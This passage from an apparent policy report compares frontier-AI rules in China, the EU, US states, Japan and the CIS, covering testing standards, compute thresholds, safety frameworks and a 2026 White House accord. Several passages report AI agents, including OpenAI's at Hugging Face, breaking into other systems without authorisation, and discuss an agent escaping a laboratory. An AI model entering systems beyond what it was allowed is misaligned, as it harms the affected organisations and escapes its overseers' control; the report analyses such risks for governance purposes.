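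Neither the American state laws nor the EU's Code of Practice contains numerical requirements like these. However, the standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and its rules for building the banks don't require different questions for the final assessment. A model trained on its test questions will get an inflated score, although monthly updates to the bank and the officials' own questions reduce the problem. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures in such a fiercely competitive industry with so many new models.

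A larger limitation is that the 31 risks do not explicitly include cyberattacks, loss of human control or help with biological weapons, three of the dangers that signatories of the European code must always consider. The entries for terrorism and for "other content prohibited by laws" might catch some dangerous requests. But the tests examine answers to questions, not harmful actions like those of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

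### No compute threshold and no notice of training

Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard requires a developer to report a training run, whatever its size. The measures let officials inspect a provider and ask about the source, scale and type of its training data. An official who learned the number of active parameters (N) and training tokens (D) could work out the compute as 6 × N × D, but by then the service would normally be running.

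The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, didn't change this. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it doesn't require developers to notify anyone. It does provide a basis in national law for more specific rules later.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is closer to the American and European laws in the risks it covers. Version 2.0, of September 2025, discusses loss of control and the use of AI to obtain knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. It proposes grading risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. But the framework is guidance that developers are not legally required to follow.

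A general AI law might have gone further. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. Academics also wrote drafts, including one published in March 2024 by a group led by Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft the testing standard. That draft, which has no official status, proposed heavier duties for "critical AI", a category that would have included foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters or use, with the level to be set later.

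One rule does apply to projects before release. Since December 2023, national measures on research ethics have required outside experts to conduct a second review of certain sensitive work, including the development of models that can mobilise or steer public opinion. Once a project is approved, the institution has 30 days to enter it in a national register. In principle, officials could learn of a new model this way while its developer was still building it. However, the rule covers models because they can influence opinion, and it is unclear how consistently AI companies follow the procedure.

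### Services in China, models elsewhere

Because Chinese law regulates the service, it covers small models with a large audience and misses large models with none. DeepSeek's V3 is a good example of the first. According to the company, the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold and about 3 per cent of the American and Korean ones. A public chatbot based on the model still needs a filing in China. The table compares this model with the larger example used earlier, which was trained with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming that the developer is large enough for California's main duties.

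| Model and use | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, public chatbot | Security assessment and filing | Basic duties for general-purpose models; no notice of training | None under SB 53 |
| 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, sold only to businesses | No filing if the customers don't offer it to the public | Notice, evaluation and incident reports | Safety framework, model report and incident reports |
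| 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, used only by its developer | No filing | Notice if the developer intends to sell it in the EU | Safety framework and summaries of risks from internal use |

The last row matters because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. If a Chinese developer's agents did the same during a test, the Interim Measures wouldn't apply, since the developer would not yet be serving the public. Other Chinese law might apply. Rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. A Chinese hospital would have to report serious damage to its computers, but it might not know which model was responsible.

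Publishing a model's weights is harder to classify. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A download is neither, but officials could read the "etc." to include it. Most large developers that publish weights also run a chatbot, so they usually have to deal with the CAC either way.

The Chinese government may still know about large training runs, even though developers have no duty to notify it. Developers depend on officials for data-centre permits and often for public money, so they would find an informal question hard to ignore. But officials have to ask first, whereas the EU's rule requires developers to notify without being asked.

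The rule is attractive to a government trying to catch up because laboratories can experiment without paperwork while the state still checks what reaches the public, whose opinions it cares about most. Ordinary product regulation similarly lets manufacturers build prototypes freely, but an AI prototype that can copy itself or enter other people's computers could cause harm before release.

### What Chinese developers have promised and published

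Chinese law doesn't require a developer to publish a safety framework. The standard calls for narrower disclosures, such as a service's limitations, its intended users and a summary of the models it uses. Any disclosures about frontier risks have therefore come from voluntary promises.

Zhipu AI signed the international pledges made in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models by trying to make them misbehave, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. These commitments are similar to the Western pledges but include no date for publishing a framework.

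By December 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. The most substantial Chinese document came from a state-backed research institute, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which published a risk-management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

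The laboratory also tested recent Chinese and foreign models against these lines. It found that none had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and it couldn't rule out that models had also crossed the yellow lines for biological and chemical risks. The tests show that Chinese researchers can assess the kinds of danger that the national standard leaves out. DeepSeek has published safety results too, in its September 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature*. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with its filtering system added. But these results describe one model at one time and don't commit the company to act on the next one, as a framework would.

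### Whether the Chinese rules have spread

South Korea and the drafters of Brazil's bill borrowed from American and European rules. Vietnam's requirement to notify a ministry of risky systems is a little like Chinese filing, but so many regulations require prior notice that the similarity is not good evidence of copying.

A foreign legislature would struggle to adopt the whole Chinese system. The first group of risks is specific to China's political order, and the filing system works partly because the state can block foreign services that don't comply. The testing method would be easier to adopt. A government could keep the fixed samples, the pass marks and the check for excessive refusals, but write its own list of risks. It could work from a translation of the standard, or wait for Chinese bodies to win support for similar methods in an international standards organisation such as ISO.

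The standard also already has effects abroad through the many model weights that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download. Its main test applies to a model's unfiltered answers, so developers have to build compliance into the weights. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when the 2024 technical document was the guide to filing. Users outside China soon found that the model avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown even when they ran it on their own computers. The American company Perplexity then retrained R1 to answer questions about these subjects and published the new version.

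This is close to the *de facto* Brussels effect. People in other countries use models shaped by the CAC's tests, though no foreign parliament voted for those tests. The effect is weaker than a law, because anyone with the skill and computing power can undo the training, as Perplexity did. It is also limited to the models' answers, since the filing requirement, the keyword lists and the CAC's power to suspend a service apply only in China.

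### The AI dialogue with the United States

Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks but did not agree on further meetings. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the talks, which resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two sides held a first session during trade consultations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September.

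The governments announced the arrangement at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical and describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

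Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording". Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange, which supports the Chinese account of a session in September, although Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* describes the November talks as the first.

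The two sides differ more seriously over the dialogue's purpose. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Trump said in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

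On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. That could allow testing methods to pass between the two countries without either changing its law. The Shanghai laboratory's tests would be a better starting point than the national standard because they cover dangers that American developers also look for.

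Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a breakthrough. It is unclear whether He and Bessent also held the dialogue's second session, which was due that month.

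Bessent also told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi's public remark about human control is compatible with it but much more general, so for now the US side is the only source for the agreement.

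The incident channel is the part of the arrangement closest to the reporting duties in national laws, and it depends on them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first need to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent entering systems in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

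Triolo's trigger would cover the Hugging Face attack, but Chan's might not. Neither the United States nor China has a national reporting duty written for such a case. California's definition of an incident would probably exclude a break-in that hurt nobody. China's cybersecurity rules place the reporting duty first on the operator of the damaged network, which may be in another country. Under current rules, if an agent escaped from a laboratory in either country, whether the other government was warned would probably depend on the developer choosing to tell its own government.

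## Voluntary commitments: the Seoul pledges and the G7 code

Leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before the American state laws and the EU's Code of Practice called for them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish them under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The G7 had already adopted a broader code of conduct for developers. None of this was law, so a company that broke its commitments risked criticism but not a fine.

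### What the companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) names nine American signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

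Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which it considered a danger intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep them below the thresholds, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies kept discretion on other points. They agreed to assess risks before releasing a model, but before and during training only "as appropriate". Each company chooses its own risk thresholds. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking their work, so a company that involves nobody can say so, as it can in California's model reports. The commitments cover evaluation and publication, but they don't require a company to tell anyone about a planned training run. They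 also set no compute threshold. They define frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which is almost the phrase in the EU's Act.

One paragraph of the Seoul pledges lists eight practices, such as protecting unreleased weights, rewarding outsiders who find faults and helping users to recognise AI-generated images. The same eight, in the same order, make up the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from seven American companies in July 2023. Within ten months, companies based in Seoul, Abu Dhabi and Beijing had accepted the same list.

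There was already reason to doubt such promises. At the first summit in this series, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported the following April that three of the four had not yet provided that access.

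### Who published, and what reviewers found

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025. Nvidia had only just published its policy, so at most eleven of the twenty signatories met the February deadline, and xAI's document was a draft. The total was still twelve that December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, then listed six signatories with no published framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

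Mistral has also signed the EU's code, so the AI Office should receive a framework for any Mistral model with systemic risk, even if the company does not publish one.

The most detailed review of the twelve documents comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a reason for each of the 780 scores, with supporting quotations. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. They also worked out what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion:

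| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The four figures in the last column average 51 per cent, which is also the overall score for this imaginary company. The gap is widest in governance, which a company can improve without new science. It could appoint a senior risk officer or have its internal auditors check the safety work, as banks do. Only Anthropic described anything like a senior risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

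Risk analysis is the weakest area even for the leading companies. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept, and many of the limits depended on unmeasurable words such as "severe". Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies kept discretion over the largest decisions, for example by writing that they "may consider" pausing development. Several measured their risks against those of competitors. If all companies did this, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework.

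These scores need careful interpretation. The benchmark is SaferAI's own proposal, and it holds documents one or two years old to the demanding standard of industries with decades of accidents behind them. The reviewers scored written commitments, so careful companies that write little down will score too low, and careless ones with well-written documents too high. But the companies promised written commitments in Seoul, and outsiders can hold them only to those.

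Other reviewers have also given low marks. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism. It also cites the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in October 2025, was more favorable. It compared company frameworks in order to recommend future standards and, according to CSIS, found them well aligned with the EU's code. These findings are compatible, because a framework can cover every topic in the code with little detail on any of them.

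Companies also revise these documents quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Semafor reported that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Two months later, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS considers this decision consistent with the Seoul commitments but points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to make it. The European Commission has since gained the power to restrict a model's sale.

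### The G7 code and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7 code is older than the Seoul commitments and covers more subjects. Japan, which chaired the group in 2023, began the negotiations at that year's Hiroshima summit. The leaders published the code on 30 October, the day President Biden signed his executive order. Its eleven actions include testing models before release, watching for misuse afterwards, sharing information about incidents and disclosing risk-management policies. Others concern labelling AI-generated content, copyright and the use of AI against problems such as climate change. The code has no list of signatories, sets no deadline and does not specify a level of danger at which a developer should stop.

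A code that nobody signs is hard to monitor, so the G7 asked the OECD to design a questionnaire. Twenty organisations from ten countries tried out a draft in 2024, and the OECD launched the final version in February 2025. Its seven sections cover:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and protecting information;
- transparency about advanced systems;
- governance and handling of incidents;
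- marking AI-generated content;
- research on safety;
- benefits to society.

Most questions ask an organisation to describe its general practices, such as how it defines and classifies risks, whether it uses outside experts to test its systems, and how people can report a fault. The answers therefore contain little about any particular model and no notice of training runs.

The OECD published the first answers in April 2025. *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?*, which it published that September, analysed reports from twenty organisations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had answered, as had Japanese companies including Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank, but Meta and xAI had not. The twenty also included some small firms and a South Korean school, since any organisation that says it develops advanced AI systems can take part. The paper found that tools for marking AI-generated content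 were still uncommon outside the largest companies.

The OECD does not verify the answers, so any checking falls to readers. It publishes them online in a common format and asks organisations to update them every year. A journalist can therefore compare what two companies say about outside testing, or what one company said in successive years, more easily than with frameworks that differ in length and structure. But the scheme offers no way to complain about an answer that seems false.

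### Japan's reliance on voluntary reports

Japan has built its national policy around this system. In guidelines issued in April 2024, the government told companies that develop advanced AI to follow the Hiroshima code. Parliament passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025, which took full effect that September. The act is mainly about research, computing infrastructure and wider use of AI. It set up a headquarters led by the prime minister to write a national plan, and it requires the government to prepare guidelines that follow international norms.

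The Act requires businesses to cooperate with government measures but sets no penalty for refusing. Officials can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then advise or guide the companies involved. Neither the Act nor the guidelines require a developer to notify anyone of a training run, submit test results or publish a framework. South Korea's law also exists largely to promote the industry, but its drafters added Article 32 and a compute threshold.

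The Japanese government made this choice partly because it believed the country was behind in developing and using AI, and that existing laws on copyright, privacy and product safety already covered many harms. It had led the Hiroshima negotiations, so it also had a diplomatic interest in showing that the code could work. Japanese ministries have also long influenced companies through informal guidance, which firms tend to follow because they will need the ministry's goodwill again.

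Informal guidance works less well on developers based outside Japan. NTT has good reason to answer a Japanese ministry's questions fully, but an American developer depends much less on that ministry. The OECD questionnaire partly makes up for this, because American companies answer it for an international audience. But Japan's AI Act gives officials no way to make a foreign developer report if it publishes nothing and ignores the questionnaire.

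### How a company policy became a legal duty

Anthropic's first policy drew substantially on the work of METR, which had promoted the idea of stating in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Governments then adopted the idea in stages.

| Date | Step | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | A developer sets conditions for its own future models |
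| Autumn 2023 | Britain asks leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit | A government requests the document |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | A common outline and a deadline |
| July 2025 | Independent experts complete the EU's code | Signatories must send the framework to a regulator, which can fine them under the Act from August 2026 |
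| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, or face a fine |
| Summer 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | An outside auditor must check compliance, from 2028 |

Britain's request was mild. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* says the government had "encouraged" companies to publish, to help them share good practice and win public trust.

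In Seoul, companies pledged to explain publicly why they had changed their approach. Stelling and colleagues later found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification, often without a record of changes that would let outsiders tell sensible revisions from weakened commitments. SB 53 turns the Seoul pledge into a legal duty. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law still allows a developer to weaken its framework if it explains why.

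Making a framework binding also gives companies a reason to promise less in it. A company that breaks a voluntary promise to stop training at a certain level of danger loses some reputation. In California it could also be fined for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. If it had written only that it "may consider" stopping, it could hardly break the promise. The statutes limit this problem by requiring developers to address certain topics, but none of the three states sets a minimum level of safety. The EU's code calls for more detail, and the AI Office can question a company about a vague answer.

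### The CSIS comparison of nine frameworks

CSIS compared six American state bills with the safety chapter of the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and a model transparency law that Anthropic proposed in 2025. The bills were SB 1047, Michigan's H.B. 4668, Massachusetts's S. 2630 and the three that became law. All nine documents include a safety framework, its publication at least in part, an assessment of the model's risks, and steps to reduce them. All but Anthropic's proposal also require security measures, such as protection for the model's weights. CSIS finds that omission surprising, since weights are among a developer's most valuable assets.

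Jurisdictions agree much less on which models to cover. Citing estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more above 10^25. On those figures, the EU's highest tier covers roughly six times as many models as California's law. Michigan's bill uses spending instead of operations as its threshold. It would apply to a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and $100 million on all its models within a year, apparently to catch cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek's R1.

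The nine texts also differ on which harms they cover. All the American bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most add loss of control. They also set a high minimum of deaths or damage for a catastrophe. The EU sets no such minimum and adds large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The texts also differ on outside evaluation. Michigan's bill would require it, as Illinois does, but the Massachusetts bill would only require developers to say whether they used it, as the California and New York laws do.

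CSIS calls the four shared measures "an emerging global baseline", but its sample doesn't support so broad a claim. Six of the nine texts come from American states whose legislators borrowed from one another, one comes from a developer, and the companies helped negotiate the Seoul text. South Korea's Article 32 does not require operators to publish a framework, and China does not require a framework at all. The baseline does exist in the United States and the EU, which matter most because the leading developers work or sell there.

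### Two readings of the convergence

In the more favourable account, voluntary commitments let governments try out a rule before imposing it. California's legislature describes roughly this in the opening findings of SB 53, noting that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. METR's count supports this, since eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework for severe risks. Legislators could also see that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had written frameworks and still released models. Bommasani and colleagues recommended building on industry expertise in this way, along with independent checks of companies' claims.

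However, the trial showed only that companies could write frameworks. Nobody had measured whether the frameworks made models safer, and the SaferAI review appeared in December 2025, after California and the EU had finalized their texts.

The less favourable account is that companies wrote the rules that later bound them. The main evidence is what legislators removed. SB 1047's shutdown requirement has not reappeared in any later bill that CSIS examined, and New York dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models from the final version of its act. Industry opposition helped remove outside audits in both California and New York. The surviving duties are mostly things the leading developers already did. Anthropic published its proposal while legislators were debating the bills, explicitly to influence them, and later endorsed SB 53.

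The companies did not get everything they wanted. The state laws and the EU's code all set deadlines for reporting incidents, which neither Anthropic's proposal nor the Seoul commitments did. The code kept outside evaluation despite industry complaints that it went beyond the Act, and Illinois kept its audit. Senator Wiener had also proposed compulsory safety protocols in SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul pledges did not come first.

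CSIS prefers a third explanation, which it calls coevolution. The same small group of people worked on many of these texts. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani helped lead work on both the code and the California report. The same few developers and many of the same campaign groups, some of which shared funders, commented on every draft.

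This explains why the texts are alike but not why some provisions survived and others did not. The second account better explains the central duty, under which the developer writes its own standard and the state mainly holds the developer to it. That arrangement began with companies and their advisers, and no American legislature has replaced it with limits of its own. The first account fits the duties that legislators added, such as the duty to explain changes, because those respond to faults in the voluntary documents.

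### The White House Accord of September 2026

The US government also turned to a voluntary commitment after developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments.

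Each company agreed to four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes at length:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work;
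4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The last two address weaknesses that SaferAI found in the companies' frameworks. In other ways the accord commits companies to less than the Seoul pledges did. None of its four layers involves publishing anything, setting a threshold or withholding a model. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

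The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) finds many of the same principles in the FRONTIER Act before Congress, and notes that California has just created a process for validating AI auditors. The law firm also points out that the companies' promise to meet regularly to set standards could create legal risk, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A statute would reduce that risk, since each company would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its competitors.

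The accord cannot replace the state laws. Even their incident-reporting rules give way only to an equivalent federal standard, and the four layers include no duty to report incidents. If a company advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord, the Federal Trade Commission might still bring a case against it, but for deceiving consumers rather than for breaking the accord.

On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the first announcements that gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Its members nevertheless met the six signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and the White House announced a timetable, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.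 By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether its models enter other systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also "aim" to have held the board committee's first meeting by then.

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. The timetable does not require the companies to publish the auditors' findings, but Illinois will.

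## Model laws: the CIS text of 2025 and a possible text for training runs

Unlike a voluntary code, which depends on the companies that sign it, a model law depends on legislatures. Experts or officials draft a complete statute, which binds nobody until a legislature enacts it, with or without changes. New York copied a law that California had written for itself, but the drafters of a model law write for many legal systems at once, so they can decide in advance which clauses every legislature should keep and which each may rewrite. Regional assemblies have begun to draft model laws on AI, but these apparently contain no rule on large training runs.

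### UNCITRAL's method and record

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which the General Assembly set up in 1966, has long experience with model laws. Its Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration dates from 1985. In arbitration, two companies agree to have a private panel, rather than a court, settle their disputes. National laws still govern when a court may intervene or cancel the panel's award, and before 1985 those rules varied widely.

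A working group of member states drafted the law between 1982 and 1984. Other governments and bodies such as the International Chamber of Commerce attended as observers and could speak. The group worked by consensus, which was slow but left few governments with a reason to reject the result. The full Commission adopted the text in June 1985, and that December the General Assembly recommended that states consider it. UNCITRAL also published the preparatory papers, so judges can look up why the drafters chose an unclear phrase.

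States have made both small and large changes to the text. The model sets the number of arbitrators at three if the parties haven't agreed on one, but Singapore and India reduced this to one, which is cheaper. Germany applied the law to domestic as well as international disputes. England never enacted it but borrowed much of it in 1996, while keeping a right of appeal on points of law, which the model excludes. The drafters planned for some local variation; for example, Article 6 has a blank where each state names the court that will supervise arbitrations.

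More than 90 states now have legislation based on the model, in more than 120 jurisdictions, because provinces and territories often legislate separately. UNCITRAL calls its list indicative because it relies on what governments report and can include states that changed much of the text. The total is therefore better evidence that the model is popular than that the resulting laws are uniform.

No international court interprets the resulting statutes. Under an article added in 2006, national judges should consider the law's "international origin" and the need for uniform application. Since 1988 UNCITRAL has also collected summaries of national decisions in a free database, so a judge in Nairobi can look up how a court in Toronto read the same clause. Judges are free to ignore these decisions and sometimes do. Under the model, a court can cancel an award that conflicts with "public policy",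 and India's statute has nearly the same words. In 2003 India's Supreme Court read them to cover awards that were plainly illegal under Indian law, which gave losing parties a way to reargue their cases. Singapore's highest court, interpreting almost identical words, held in 2006 that a mere error of law was not enough. India's parliament narrowed the clause in 2015.

UNCITRAL is unlikely to write a model law on training runs, because its mandate is private trade law. Its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) covers AI only when it is used to make or carry out contracts.

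### The CIS model law on AI

The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) links Russia with most of the other former Soviet republics. Delegations from their parliaments form the Interparliamentary Assembly (IPA CIS), which meets in St Petersburg and produces model laws much faster than UNCITRAL. The Assembly adopted 32 model laws and other documents in 2025, on subjects as varied as radioactive waste and prize competitions, according to its annual report, *Информация об итогах деятельности Межпарламентской Ассамблеи государств — участников СНГ в 2025 году* (2026).

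The CIS Interparliamentary Assembly (IPA CIS) adopted the model law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" on 18 April 2025. A research institute of the Belarusian academy of sciences drafted it over almost two years and announced its adoption in UIIP NAS of Belarus' *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (2025). IPA CIS's *Work Continues on Draft Model Law on Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) lists comments on one version from Sberbank (a Russian bank that develops its own language models), Russia's digital ministry, and experts from Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Russia. A committee that included legislators from eight countries approved the draft in March 2025. According to IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025), the law aims to establish common terminology and principles for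 using AI, and also provides for state support.

The Assembly had already adopted recommendations on AI in 2023. Andrianova (2025), in *Подходы международных организаций к вопросам регулирования искусственного интеллекта*, summarises their eleven legal and eight ethical principles. The Assembly advised governments to coordinate their laws to build a single market for AI, to keep people in control of AI systems as far as technically possible, and to avoid unjustified barriers to new technology.

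The fullest review of the draft model law is *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies*, by the Russian legal scholars Tereschenko and Tokolov (2025). They say the draft covers AI from research to disposal and excludes only military and defence systems. They think this scope is too broad because the draft has almost no rules for the individual stages. The draft also gives researchers, producers, developers and investors a single list of duties, without saying who must do what. An investor who only supplies money, for example, can't analyse an AI system in real time or manage its risks at every stage.

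Much of that list matches proposals by Natallia Minko, a researcher at Belarus's national centre for legislation. In *Государственное регулирование отношений в области искусственного интеллекта*, Minko proposes requiring developers to test a technology beforehand, manage its risks at every phase, and keep a traceable record of its data and design decisions. Whoever puts it into service would have to make sure it had been tested. When necessary, owners and operators would give authorities "black box" data, which records how the system reached its decisions.

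Of the three duties compared here, these proposals include only evaluation, which they describe in general terms. They don't specify which dangers to test for, what standard the tests must meet or who should receive the results. None of the duties that Minko or Tereschenko and Tokolov describe depends on training compute or requires notice of a training run. The adopted law may differ from the draft in places, but the Assembly presents it as a law of shared terms, principles and state support, so it very probably contains neither kind of duty.

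Tereschenko and Tokolov recommend the EU's AI Act as a comparison and describe it as a law on finished products that does not cover research and development. Their description fits most of the Act but omits the Chapter V duty to give notice before training, so a drafter who relied on it would have missed the European rule most relevant to training runs.

### What CIS members enacted

Kazakhstan is the best test of the model law's influence because it enacted a general AI law on 17 November 2025, seven months after the Assembly adopted the model. IPA CIS reports that Kazakhstan used the model as the basis for the law's terminology and for principles such as human well-being, transparency, explainability, safety and human control.

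The dates suggest a looser connection. Chambers' *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan on Artificial Intelligence* records that the lower house approved the bill at first reading on 14 May 2025, 26 days after the Assembly's vote. Kazakhstan must have written most of the bill before the model law was final, although its legislators and experts had seen earlier drafts.

The definitions don't match closely either. Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines AI as a "functional ability" to imitate human cognitive functions. The Assembly's 2023 recommendations define it as a set of technological solutions that can do so. The definition in Uzbekistan's national AI strategy of October 2024 is much closer to the recommendations, but both resemble the one in Russia's 2019 AI strategy. So this vocabulary was spreading from Moscow well before there was a model law.

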